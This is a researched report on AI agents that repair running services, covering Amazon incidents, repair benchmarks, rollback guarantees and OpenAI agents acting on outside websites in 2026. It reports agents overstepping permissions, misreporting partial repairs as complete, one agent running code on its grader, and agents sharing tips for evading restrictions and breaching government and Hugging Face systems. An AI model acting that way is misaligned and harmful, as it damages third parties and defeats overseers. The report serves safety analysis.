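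Human approval can go out of date in the same way. If an engineer approves an agent's repair at 2:00 and the agent carries it out at 2:20, a colleague may have changed the system in between. Cancelling an approval whenever the relevant part of the system changes would protect against this, but during a serious incident the system may change every few minutes, and an agent that had to ask again each time might never make the repair.

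### Advice from an outdated wiki

Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. The worst lasted six hours on 5 March, when shoppers could not check out, open their account information or see prices. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the site's infrastructure, used part of the next weekly operations meeting to examine what had gone wrong.

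A document prepared for that meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions, and Fortune (2026) reports that CNBC also saw the original wording. Treadwell wrote in the same period that Amazon had not yet fully established best practices and safeguards for using generative AI.

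Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code or AWS. In that one incident, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon said the cause was still "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have.

That last claim is hard to reconcile with the one about the wiki. Amazon may mean that its safeguards should have contained the mistake whatever its cause. That is a fair point about the size of the outage, but it doesn't explain why the engineer made the mistake. By Amazon's own account, the AI tool's advice was part of the reason.

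The person who deleted the line may have been correcting an error, so the line is weaker evidence than it seems. But Amazon's denial does not show that the line was wrong, because the denial is about outages within one week and the line described a pattern over several months.

Accounts of the new review rules differ too. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Business Insider then reported, from internal documents, a 90-day "code safety reset" on 335 of the retail systems that matter most to customers. According to NDTV, engineers had to document each change to these systems and get two reviews before deploying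 it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes the measures as temporary and meant to add "controlled friction" while Amazon built longer-term safeguards.

Amazon's denial and the reported reset could both be accurate if the reset covered every change to those systems, with or without AI. Such a rule would also be easier to enforce than one for "AI-assisted" changes, which depends on engineers disclosing that they used AI. When an engineer reads an AI tool's advice and then types the command, the change may show no sign that AI was involved.

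### What a second person can catch

In the retail incident, there was already a human between the AI and the live system. The engineer read the AI's advice, believed it and acted on it. A second engineer might have known that the wiki page was out of date, but one who checked the advice against the same page would have approved it.

Requiring approval would have been much more likely to prevent the Kiro outage. Requests to delete a live environment are rare, and a reviewer can see the danger in the request itself. A colleague who had not been working on the original fault would probably have asked what else depended on the environment, or whether a smaller repair would work.

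Reviewers also need evidence beyond the agent's own explanation. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on AWS research into how agents fail after deployment. The longer an agent reasons without checking the real system, the less accurate its assumptions about that system become. If it then writes a summary for a reviewer, the summary will contain the same wrong assumptions but may still be clear and persuasive.

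The number of requests also matters. Brandwine said that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. Suppose a reviewer approves 200 changes a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. In a five-day week, the reviewer will see about one harmful change and 999 harmless ones, and will learn from the harmless ones to regard careful reading as a waste of time.

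Brandwine was drawing on experience and gave no measurements of Amazon's reviewers. Hembree points out that Amazon has a commercial reason to argue against human checkpoints, because they slow down the agents it sells. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that Google, Microsoft and IBM agree with Amazon, though they sell AI too. Amazon's argument still seems right for long runs of routine requests, but much less convincing for a rare request to delete something.

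It is also hard to reconcile with the peer review that Amazon introduced after the Kiro outage. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counted as a "peer", or whether the review covered production access for an agent. If colleagues review who gets access to production, they make a few important decisions and can consider each one properly, but they will not see what an agent later does with that access. If they review every action, they would see a deletion before it happened, but they would also face the repetition that Brandwine describes.

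Brandwine prefers "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record which person it acted for. That person remains responsible for the result. The agent's permissions are tightly limited, and automated guardrails replace a person's final approval. In December, by contrast, Kiro reportedly acted with its engineer's permissions. A separate identity would let Amazon give an agent less access than the engineer who runs it. Holding the engineer responsible gives them a reason to set the agent up carefully, but it does not stop a deletion once the agent has sent the command.

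*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the team that runs Kiro's servers uses an agent in a way that leaves people fewer decisions to make. The agent investigates alarms with read-only access to the team's AWS accounts. Of its tool calls, 96.9% only read information, and the team can put controls on the rest. After an alarm at 2:33 one Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis and a recommended action in 13 minutes and 35 seconds. The engineer on call read them and decided what to do. Every claim the agent posts links to the query behind it, so the engineer can check the evidence.

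The same agent has traced a fault to software that another system supplied. An alarm had suggested that a whole AI model was short of capacity. The agent matched each error to the group of servers that had handled the request, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two groups. Following this up exposed a hidden bug in a service the team depended on. The agents can escalate problems like this, and a shared tracker ensures that ten agents looking at the same incident send only one ticket. An outside company's agent could do the same if the system owner had somewhere to receive such reports.

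An engineer woken in the middle of the night might still accept a plausible diagnosis without checking it. Somarouthu reports hundreds of corrections over thousands of completed runs, so the team's engineers evidently do disagree with the agent. The figure doesn't show how many of the agent's mistakes they missed.

Counting reviews would not show this either. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a memo to Amazon's software engineers published in October 2026, calls measures such as AI use, code changes and reviews "deeply flawed", although it also finds that they correlate well with results. Two people can satisfy a two-review rule just by clicking "approve". A more informative test would be to slip in occasional harmful changes, blocked from reaching production, and see how often reviewers reject them.

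### What customers can learn

AWS promises a public postmortem only when an event has "broad and significant customer impact" and meets further conditions, such as the failure of a significant share of a service's infrastructure. AWS listed 18 postmortems between 2011 and July 2026, and none covered the Kiro outage. That omission was consistent with the criteria, which are based on an incident's size. However, other companies can learn more from a small incident with a new kind of cause than from a large one with a familiar cause.

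The October postmortem gave customers information they could act on. Those who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use the copies, though updates to and from Northern Virginia lagged. Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, was looking up user groups through Northern Virginia, so some customers with systems in other parts of the world could not run queries for about an hour and a half. A customer would have found it hard to discover that dependency from outside Amazon. Customers outside Northern Virginia who signed in with Redshift's "local" users avoided the problem. InfoQ (2025) reported that the postmortem started discussions about redundancy, multi-region systems and leaving the public cloud.

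Customers can read Amazon's short rebuttal and press reports about the Kiro outage based on anonymous sources. The Decoder reports that Amazon posted a postmortem internally, and Amazon says it reviews incidents regardless of customer impact. Amazon's staff therefore probably know what task the engineers gave Kiro, whether it requested approval before deleting the environment, and why recovery took so long.

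Whether the AWS engineer switched off the confirmation prompt or clicked "yes" matters little to users of Cost Explorer. It matters more to companies that use Kiro on their own systems, because they must decide which actions it may take without approval. If the engineer switched off the prompt, those companies should make it harder for their own staff to do so. If the engineer clicked "yes", the companies need a narrower role or a second reviewer, because the prompt alone was not enough.

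Amazon has legitimate reasons to keep the full document private. Engineers may write more frankly about their mistakes for colleagues than for the public, and details of access controls could help an attacker. Amazon could still publish a page on what the agent asked for and who approved it, without names or technical secrets. PocketOS and Railway each published evidence that the other had left out, but Amazon holds all the records in the Kiro case, so no other company can supply what it omits.

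## Tests of agents that repair running services

Amazon has not published how often its agents choose harmful repairs, but researchers have begun to measure this on test systems. They set up a copy of an online service, break it on purpose and let an agent try to fix it. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 also record what else the agent changes.

### Breaking a service on purpose

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 repair tasks. Thirteen use a workplace chat service modelled on Slack, six use the business software ERPNext, and one uses Saleor, which runs online shops. Each trial starts a fresh copy of the service on Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many machines, while simulated users send it traffic. The fault may be a wrong setting, a small defect in the code, or a problem that appears only while the service is running. The agent has one hour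 to repair it and can read metrics and logs. In some tasks the agent gets only a few repair commands, and in others it can edit and rebuild part of the code.

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in conditions closer to an engineer's shift. Nobody tells the agent that anything is wrong. About sixty faults arrive at an increasing rate over an hour, in one of three demonstration applications with between 11 and 41 services. Every two minutes the agent runs, receives all the alerts so far and its own notes, and has 110 seconds to act. Each fault lasts four to twelve minutes before the benchmark removes it, so around six are usually active at once.

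The faults come from a catalogue of 700. In one, a new price check reads only the whole-number part of a price, so the shop rejects everything that costs less than a dollar. Code defects like this one pass the service's own tests before they go live, as many real bugs do. Other faults include wrong settings, machines that run out of resources, and services that become slow or unreachable.

### Scores

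Incident-Arena keeps simulated traffic running for three minutes after the agent stops and measures errors and delays. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts, and checks that the agent made only permitted changes and left protected data intact. A trial passes only if it passes every check. On every task, a scripted solution passes and doing nothing fails.

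Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 trials with ten models. The best configuration passed 64.3%. Averaged over reasoning settings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 59%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, the weakest, passed 26%. More reasoning made little difference. The eight models with the same five reasoning settings together passed 39.2% of trials on the lowest setting and 43.8% on the highest, which cost 2.3 times as much.

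The agents were often good at finding the fault. They took the first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, and in 1,638 trials they carried out every step of the reference solution. Yet 672 of those trials failed. In 340, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, often leaving a backlog or duplicate records that the fault had created. In 329, a safety check failed, which Fu and colleagues describe as agents undoing their own success. In 38 cases, for example, an agent corrected the limit on a service's database connections and then raised it past the permitted maximum.

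For each fault, SRE-Marathon gives the agent a third of a point for grouping the fault's alerts correctly, another third if it also names the faulty service and the exact component or setting responsible, and the last third if it then repairs the fault in time. The score is the average over all faults, out of 100. A single attempt at a forbidden action, such as reading a protected password, halves the score, though no agent tried one.

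The best of the ten methods scored 41.3, mostly for diagnosis. An agent called ORBIT scored over 25 without carrying out any repairs. The method that repaired the most faults, 2.4% of them, was a table of rules with no AI. For example, it returned a service to its previous version when errors rose and restarted it when part of it crashed.

These results look much worse than Incident-Arena's, partly because Tian and colleagues used two cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Another reason is that faults in the marathon can disappear before an agent repairs them. In one run, Claude Code identified the faulty service, tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the benchmark rejected, and then found the correct repair two minutes before the fault was due to disappear, too late for the repair to work. In shorter runs with only five faults, all of which stayed active to the end,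 a simple agent repaired half of them, compared with 0.6% in the full marathon. Real incidents rarely arrive at sixty an hour, so the marathon is better evidence of how agents perform under pressure than of how they perform in normal conditions.

### Repairs that did damage

Neither benchmark directly measures how many working things agents broke. The closest figure from Incident-Arena is that in 448 of 1,948 failures (23%), the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change. In 261 of the 439 such cases with a usable record, the agent changed a part of the system other than the one with the fault. Some of these changes may have been harmless, and Fu and colleagues do not report how many slowed or broke anything.

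Tian and colleagues measured the effect on users by counting requests that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds. They expressed this count as a percentage of the count from a run with the same faults and no agent, so a result above 100% means that users were worse off with the agent. Seven of the 19 combinations of method and model scored above 100%. The worst result was 150.5%, for a method that put logs and other telemetry into a single prompt and carried out whatever plan Kimi K2.5 returned.

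However, this measure seems very noisy. ORBIT changed nothing, so it should have scored exactly 100%, but it scored 92.8% and 98.6%. Another method, OpsMem, took only five actions in three runs and scored 124.3%. Five very bad actions could explain that score, but chance is at least as likely an explanation. The 150.5% is harder to attribute to chance, particularly as nearly half of that method's 68 actions were on services with no active fault.

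The share of actions that went beyond the services affected by the incident is a more reliable measure, because it does not depend on chance variation in traffic. It was between 0% and 20% for most methods, but for the simple agent it was 22% with Kimi K2.5 and 35% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

In the most alarming case, from an earlier version of Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5 wrote code, hid it in a request to the machine that graded its work, and got that machine to run it. Fu and colleagues blame their own mistake of leaving out information the agent needed to submit its answer. But missing information and blocked access are normal when an agent works with another company's service, and a machine it got to run its code there would belong to someone else.

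Neither benchmark reports results for human engineers. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a separate test on live databases, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems and the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%.

An agent can also do harm by repairing a fault that isn't there. ORCA-bench, a benchmark from July 2026, tests for this with 195 cases in which nothing is wrong, alongside 884 real incidents. It uses recorded data, so agents can only write a diagnosis. According to Fu and colleagues, the weakest model invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. In a live system, an agent that acted on such a report would change something unrelated to the problem.

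### A rule against making things worse

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, tried to prevent this kind of damage with a formal guarantee. STRATUS is a group of agents that detect, diagnose and repair faults in cloud software. Its safety rule, Transactional No-Regression, treats a repair like a database transaction, which either completes or leaves no trace:

1. The agent records the state of the system and how severe its problems are.
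2. It carries out a plan of at most 20 commands.
3. It measures the severity again. If the system is running and the severity is no higher than at the start, the changes stay.
4. Otherwise a separate undo agent reverses the changes, newest first, until the system is back in its recorded state.

Severity is a weighted sum,

µ = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|,

where |A| is the number of alerts, |V| the number of broken service commitments, |L| the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights are positive. If the whole system is down, µ is infinite.

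In one example from Chen and colleagues, an agent moves work off a faulty machine. Severity rises from 12 to 18 during the move but ends at 9, so the change stays. In another, the agent installs a bad version of a program and severity rises from 15 to 30. The undo agent reverses the change, and severity returns to 15.

For the proof, suppose severity is *b* when the agents first notice the fault. Reading data changes nothing. A completed repair stays only if it leaves severity no higher than before, and a failed repair restores the previous state. So after any number of attempts, severity is at most *b*.

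Chen and colleagues' approach assumes that only one agent can change the system at a time, that undo restores the earlier state exactly, and that each attempt is short. They enforce the second assumption by refusing any action that can't be undone or replacing it with one that can. For example, the agent's tools move a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Being able to undo changes also made the agents more successful on one benchmark. STRATUS, using the now outdated model GPT-4o, solved nine of 13 repair problems when it could undo a failed attempt and try again. It solved three when it could try again without undoing the last attempt, and two when it had only one attempt. Undo made no difference on a second benchmark, largely because restarting the failed parts was enough to clear most of the faults that STRATUS solved.

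The guarantee is limited even inside one company, because it covers only the states that STRATUS's other agents can observe between attempts. Customers also use the service during an attempt, so they still experience the period at severity 30.

### When another company holds part of the system

Suppose the shop from the first example runs STRATUS, and its payments depend on an outside payment company.

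The shop can stop its own agents from making changes at the same time, but it cannot stop the payment company's engineers or other customers, which makes the comparison in step 3 unreliable. If the payment company fixes its own fault during the attempt, severity falls and the shop's agent keeps a change that did nothing or will cause trouble later. If the payment company's service gets worse, the agent throws away a good repair. Undoing a change is also risky, because if someone else has changed the same setting in the meantime, restoring the old value wipes out their change. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that even a company's own agents may have to coordinate before one of them can safely reverse its work.

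A small experiment by Fu and colleagues shows how an agent can be misled in this way. To a task that one agent configuration had solved in all 17 trials, they added a process outside the agent's reach that restored the fault about once a second. The agent then reported success in 11 of 17 trials, each time after testing its repair in the moment before the fault returned. A payment company's automation could similarly mislead a customer's agent, for example by restoring a limit that the agent had just raised.

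An agent can exactly undo a change to another company's system only if that company provides a way to do so. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, points out that an agent's effects on the outside world often cannot literally be undone, because the agent does not own them. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers provide any way to roll back. Railway lets users undo a volume deletion for 48 hours, but only because it chose to add that delay.

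When an action cannot be undone exactly, a second action, such as a refund, may compensate for it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces this idea to the "saga", a 1987 method for long database transactions in which each step is paired with another that compensates for it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a declaration for each action an agent can take, stating what reverses it, who has the authority to restore the earlier state, what compensation costs and how long reversal remains possible. A payment company could publish this for every call in its API so that an agent could refuse to make calls it cannot reverse, but the agent would still depend on the company to honour the declaration.

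The limit on the length of an attempt counts commands, which is a poor measure of effects outside the system because one call can send a thousand payments. The consequences of a short attempt can also take a long time to appear. The agent measures severity when it finishes, but a customer who was charged twice may not notice until the bank statement comes.

The severity score has a similar gap. It includes the shop's alerts and machines, and an agent could add the payment company's public status page, but not the alerts of the payment company's other customers. The agent would therefore keep a repair that crowded those customers out.

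### A reversed setting and 800 payments

Suppose that one evening the payment company takes eight seconds to answer each request. The shop's checkout waits up to 30 seconds, so payments go through, but customers complain and the shop's severity score is 9.

The agent decides that the checkout waits too long. It changes a setting so that the checkout times out after five seconds and retries the payment once with a new idempotency key, so the payment company cannot recognise the repeat. Both requests succeed, but the customer sees an error because each response arrives three seconds after its request has timed out.

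Over ten minutes, 400 customers try to pay $50 each. Severity rises to 14, so the agent restores the old setting, as the rule requires. Severity returns to 9 and the shop's configuration is the same as before, so by the rule's standard the failed attempt had no lasting effect.

The payment company has meanwhile taken 800 payments worth $40,000 for orders worth $20,000, and the shop's records show none of the orders as paid. Restoring the setting does not fix this. *Task-State Governance* (2026) lists completing a financial settlement among the actions that an agent cannot reverse. A refund is a new transaction that may take days to arrive, and it does not cover the overdraft fee of a customer whose account was nearly empty.

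The shop also has to work out what to refund. If a customer still wants the goods, the shop should return one payment and send the order. If the customer gave up and went elsewhere, it should return both. The agent does not know which is true and would have to ask.

How well the shop recovers depends on the payment company's API. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that services differ in whether they can cancel a request, recognise a duplicate or report whether a request completed. If the shop can look up each payment, it can find all 800. If it can cancel payments that have not yet settled, some customers may never lose any money.

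STRATUS's ban on actions that can't be undone would not have prevented the payments. The agent only changed a setting, and that change could be fully undone. The checkout then sent the payments, as it was configured to do under the new setting. To catch the problem in advance, the agent would have had to classify the setting by what it causes other software to send.

Narrow permissions make recovery harder. If the shop has sensibly chosen a token that does not cover refunds, the agent cannot refund payments it sent during a failed attempt. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* proposes that permission for an action should include permission to compensate for it. If the payment company offered a token that allowed refunds only for payments sent during the failed attempt, the shop could do this without much extra risk. Otherwise a person should handle the refunds, which may be better anyway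 because so many customers would need to be asked what they want.

Trying the new setting on 1% of checkouts would have been the easiest protection. The agent would have seen the same errors, but four customers would have paid twice instead of 400. An attempt that can send payments needs a limit on how many it sends, even if its commands are already limited. If the payment company had a way to preview the change, using it could have prevented even those four double payments.

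### No benchmark has an outside company in it

None of these benchmarks puts part of the system behind another organisation's API. Every service in Incident-Arena runs in the benchmark's own cluster. SRE-Marathon has 65 faults in which a service that others depend on fails, but that service runs in the same cluster, and the agent can read its source code. Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on the failure of a shop's payment service, among other problems, but that service is part of the test application. Fu and colleagues compare their benchmark with other live benchmarks, which run on Kubernetes applications, databases and similar systems that the tester controls.

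Incident-Arena's most restricted kind of access comes closest to the conditions of repairing an outside service, because the agent can repair the application only through a few approved interfaces. Unlike a payment company's customer, however, the agent can read the system's metrics and logs and has permission to make the repair.

A shop can't use the published scores to predict how well an agent would handle a fault at its payment company. Agents would presumably diagnose fewer faults if they could see less of the system. It is less clear that they would do more damage, because an agent with fewer permissions can also break less. Nobody has measured the damage to other customers, since the test systems have no other customers.

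A more serious problem is that these tests give agents little or no reward for holding back. When the fault is inside the payment company, the best course is often to report it, wait, and perhaps show customers a message. In Incident-Arena, doing nothing always fails because every task has a fault that the agent can fix. ORCA-bench includes cases where nothing is wrong, but it doesn't let agents act on a mistaken diagnosis. Tian and colleagues suggest that developers could train agents on SRE-Marathon's metrics. An agent trained only on faults it can fix could well learn to keep trying when it should leave the system alone.

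Researchers could build the missing test from parts that already exist. They could put the payment service in a separate cluster, hide its logs and code from the agent, give it other simulated customers, and count those customers' failed payments against the agent. In some trials the payment company would repair the fault after twenty minutes, so an agent that waited would pass. Restoring the settings would not reverse payments that had already been sent.

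Results from real operations are scarce as well. Two of the 22 systems that Zhao and colleagues examined can make changes, and neither has controlled evidence of better outcomes in production. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, recommends rules like STRATUS's that allow agents' actions to be rolled back, but notes that the evidence for its recommendations comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

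### Should agents respond first?

Some engineers think agents are already good enough to take over most of this work. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that companies designed their alerts to limit how often they wake engineers, so alarms go off rarely and miss early signs of trouble. Because an agent can look at everything at any hour, Tane would have agents investigate every alert, fix what they can, and page a human only for something truly new, with the evidence already collected. He adds that agents now write so much code that people cannot keep up with what breaks.

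Tane is building a company on this idea, and his essay contains no measurements. It describes a cautious way to start, in which a team gives an agent read access, lets it investigate the noisiest alert for two weeks, and compares its conclusions with the engineers'. In most of his examples the agent proposes a change to the code and a person decides whether to accept it. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a similar arrangement for failures in the system the company uses to build and test software. One evening an engineer heard that about 44 tests on a new service were not running and asked Claude about it. Claude found that the tests had disappeared that morning, when someone switched on a feature. A mistake there would mostly have inconvenienced Anthropic's own engineers.

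Hochstein replied the next day, warning that agents will one day make a hard incident worse before any human gets involved. He was objecting to the last step of Tane's plan, because he doubts that agents will page someone in time. In his view, an agent on call is an automatic control system, and such systems have contributed to some of the worst failures elsewhere, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Better models may not help, because he expects them to behave in more complex ways that are harder for colleagues to predict.

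The disagreement depends on whether an agent can detect its own failures, and the experiments mostly support Hochstein. On Incident-Arena's tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the necessary repair in 595 trials, and in 549 of these they declared the job complete. An agent that judges its repair complete has no reason to page anyone. STRATUS's results with GPT-4o also support his claim that failed repairs make the next one harder, since retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt did. In Tane's favour, Incident-Arena offered no human to page, and agents might admit failure more readily if asking for help counted as a good result. When Fu and colleagues repeatedly reintroduced the fault and asked whether it was resolved, the agent correctly said no in six of 17 trials.

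Repeated incidents are a better case for Tane. In *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) built an agent that records how it solved each incident and writes small programs to recognise the same fault later. This cut recovery time by 52% on faults that recurred. The agent stops when all its detectors report that the application is healthy, but they can check only what the company can observe.

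Faults at another company don't meet a condition that Tane sets for his argument. He writes that "none of this works if the agent can't see", and lists the code, logs and recent changes among the things the agent needs. A payment company's customers have none of these for that company's systems. By Tane's standard, the agent should gather what evidence it can and then page someone, who will probably have to contact the payment company.

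Another limitation of Tane's two-week trial is that it tests only diagnosis. Fu and colleagues cite R2Act, another 2026 study, in which between 39.5% and 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid repair. Even if an agent agreed with a company's engineers on every diagnosis for two weeks, the company might still know very little about what the agent would do with permission to make changes.

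## OpenAI's agents on outside websites in 2026

In 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or evaluating acted on dozens of outside websites without the owners' consent. OpenAI was the operator, and the organisations that ran the websites were the system owners. The owners were left with strange traffic or changes, no explanation and nobody to ask. An outsider's repair agent could cause the same problem, though these agents weren't repairing anything. When a website or OpenAI's own restrictions blocked the agents, they looked for indirect routes, often through public web services meant for other purposes.

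### Research questions and a security test

Most of the agents had ordinary research tasks, such as finding an obscure statistic. On 17 June, for example, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including one crude and unsuccessful hacking attempt. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) traced many of the requests to a Google benchmark question about which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related bullying.

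The intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, came from a different kind of task, a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test. The agents were supposed to look for weaknesses, but not in another company's systems.

When the story of the German developers' wiki broke, Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) described the agents' task as probably a test of hacking ability. Later evidence suggests they were working on research questions. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with tasks unrelated to security were seeking the same data at the same time as the wiki group.

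A company that sets up a hacking test knows the test is dangerous and can isolate it. But the agent that got into the Australian government's server was searching for health statistics, a task that looks safe.

### The wiki and its moderator

DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language wiki for software developers. According to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, it had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. From late May, agents used it as a noticeboard to exchange answers to their tasks and tips for evading restrictions. Ars Technica reported 18,000 messages under 3,700 names the agents had given themselves. Other counts are lower, perhaps because people counted different things as an agent's post. The lowest is 13,400 posts, in Cornelißen's *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (2026).

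A volunteer moderator noticed the first posts on 2 June and took them for spam. By 16 June there were thousands of edits a week. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator spent tens of hours deleting pages one by one, working every evening for six weeks and removing about 100 pages a day at the peak. The agents responded to the deletions by making backup pages. If the six weeks began on 2 June, the moderator was still deleting pages about three weeks after the agents stopped posting.

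A group of independent researchers, the Nightingale collective, worked out where the posts came from. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). About 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's cloud, Azure, which OpenAI uses heavily. Neither fact proves much alone, since anyone can choose such a name and Azure has many customers. The researchers also found that the posts stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI viewed the wiki. They inferred that OpenAI's staff had discovered the posts and shut the agents down.

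OpenAI did not confirm that the agents were its own until after Reuters published the story on 4 September, 94 days after the moderator saw the first posts. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the denial did not cover executives. OpenAI also called for more transparency about such incidents in its statement, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

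If the researchers are right about the visits, someone at OpenAI had the wiki's address in June and a reason to write to its moderator. OpenAI could have briefly explained the posts, said that they had stopped, and offered to delete them.

### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia, a government agency, runs a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and then got into the Medicare portal. Most of the dates of later events come from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

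| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
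| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

Nobody at Services Australia noticed the agent in June, although the agency's security centre works around the clock. OpenAI found the incident itself while reviewing what it called billions of training and evaluation runs. The size of that review may excuse much of the first 54 days of delay. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI by then knew about a security hole in a government server. The server's owner presumably had not closed it, and a criminal could have found it in the meantime.

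The email went to an address for public reports of security problems, and staff opened it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. Services Australia then took until the following Tuesday to confirm the problem. The government was therefore responsible for some of the delay. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, reports that the breach also exposed gaps in Australia's cyber defences.

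The known harm was small. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said that investigators did not believe the agent had reached any personal information. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, who called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the system had not been "in any way compromised". The second remark is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's email, in which the company admitted that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. Albanese claimed more narrowly that there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the agency's network.

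Services Australia's analysts investigated overnight and secured the portal. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, helped with the forensic work.

OpenAI apologised on 29 September. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that the company had waited to share its findings because it wanted to give the government a full account, and that it now accepts it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI promised to send its chief strategy officer before parliament and to help Australia develop ways for AI companies and governments to identify, disclose and respond to such incidents. It also said that agents in these research environments now get stored copies of web pages instead of live internet access, and that its current monitoring would have alerted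 staff to the Australian activity.

These technical changes would help website owners more than an apology, since an agent that reads a stored copy of a page sends nothing to the owner's website. But Cable and colleagues found similar activity as late as 16 September, so either the changes were not yet complete or those agents belonged to someone else.

OpenAI named two more affected Australian bodies, the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health. It decided that the events at the Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet its criterion for disclosure, because they "seemed consistent with public access". Cable and colleagues had found agents trying to hack the institute's website on 20 and 21 June, apparently without success. The institute would surely want to know about even failed attempts, because they show which parts of its website to check.

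### The UN's public figures

In the UN case, Rowan Howard-Jones, an outside engineer, told the UN's trade and development body about scans of its statistics website, UNCTADstat. Howard-Jones had found more than 16,000 of them, made between 13 April and 19 June, in the public records of a web-scanning service. Riley (2026), in *Researcher links 16,000 scans of a UN statistics portal to OpenAI agents*, reports that Howard-Jones thinks it highly likely that OpenAI ran the agents behind the scans.

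Some of the pages that the agents built for the purpose carried labels such as "OAI_META_1312", which link OpenAI to the scans. Howard-Jones also found that edits and searches about the UN body on another small wiki came from 54 Azure addresses, 45 of which had also edited DseWiki. Cloud companies reassign addresses between customers, but that much overlap is unlikely to be chance. Since OpenAI has confirmed that the DseWiki agents were its own, the overlap suggests that its agents were interested in the UN's data. Together with the labels, this makes a good case that OpenAI's agents ran the scans, which OpenAI could quickly confirm or rule out from its own logs.

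All the data were public. The scans averaged about 235 a day, a light load for a public website unless they arrived in bursts. UNCTADstat rejected 82 of them for exceeding its limits, but the requests continued. Howard-Jones did not call this hacking. He told the UN body's security team about a weakness in one of its blocks before publishing the findings on 26 September, more than five months after the first scan. Any repair was up to the UN's staff. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had offered the UN a briefing.

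### Hugging Face

Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected and stopped the attack, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, and OpenAI's security team found the unusual activity on its side. Cable and colleagues date the attack to 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face then disclosed it publicly, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its models were responsible.

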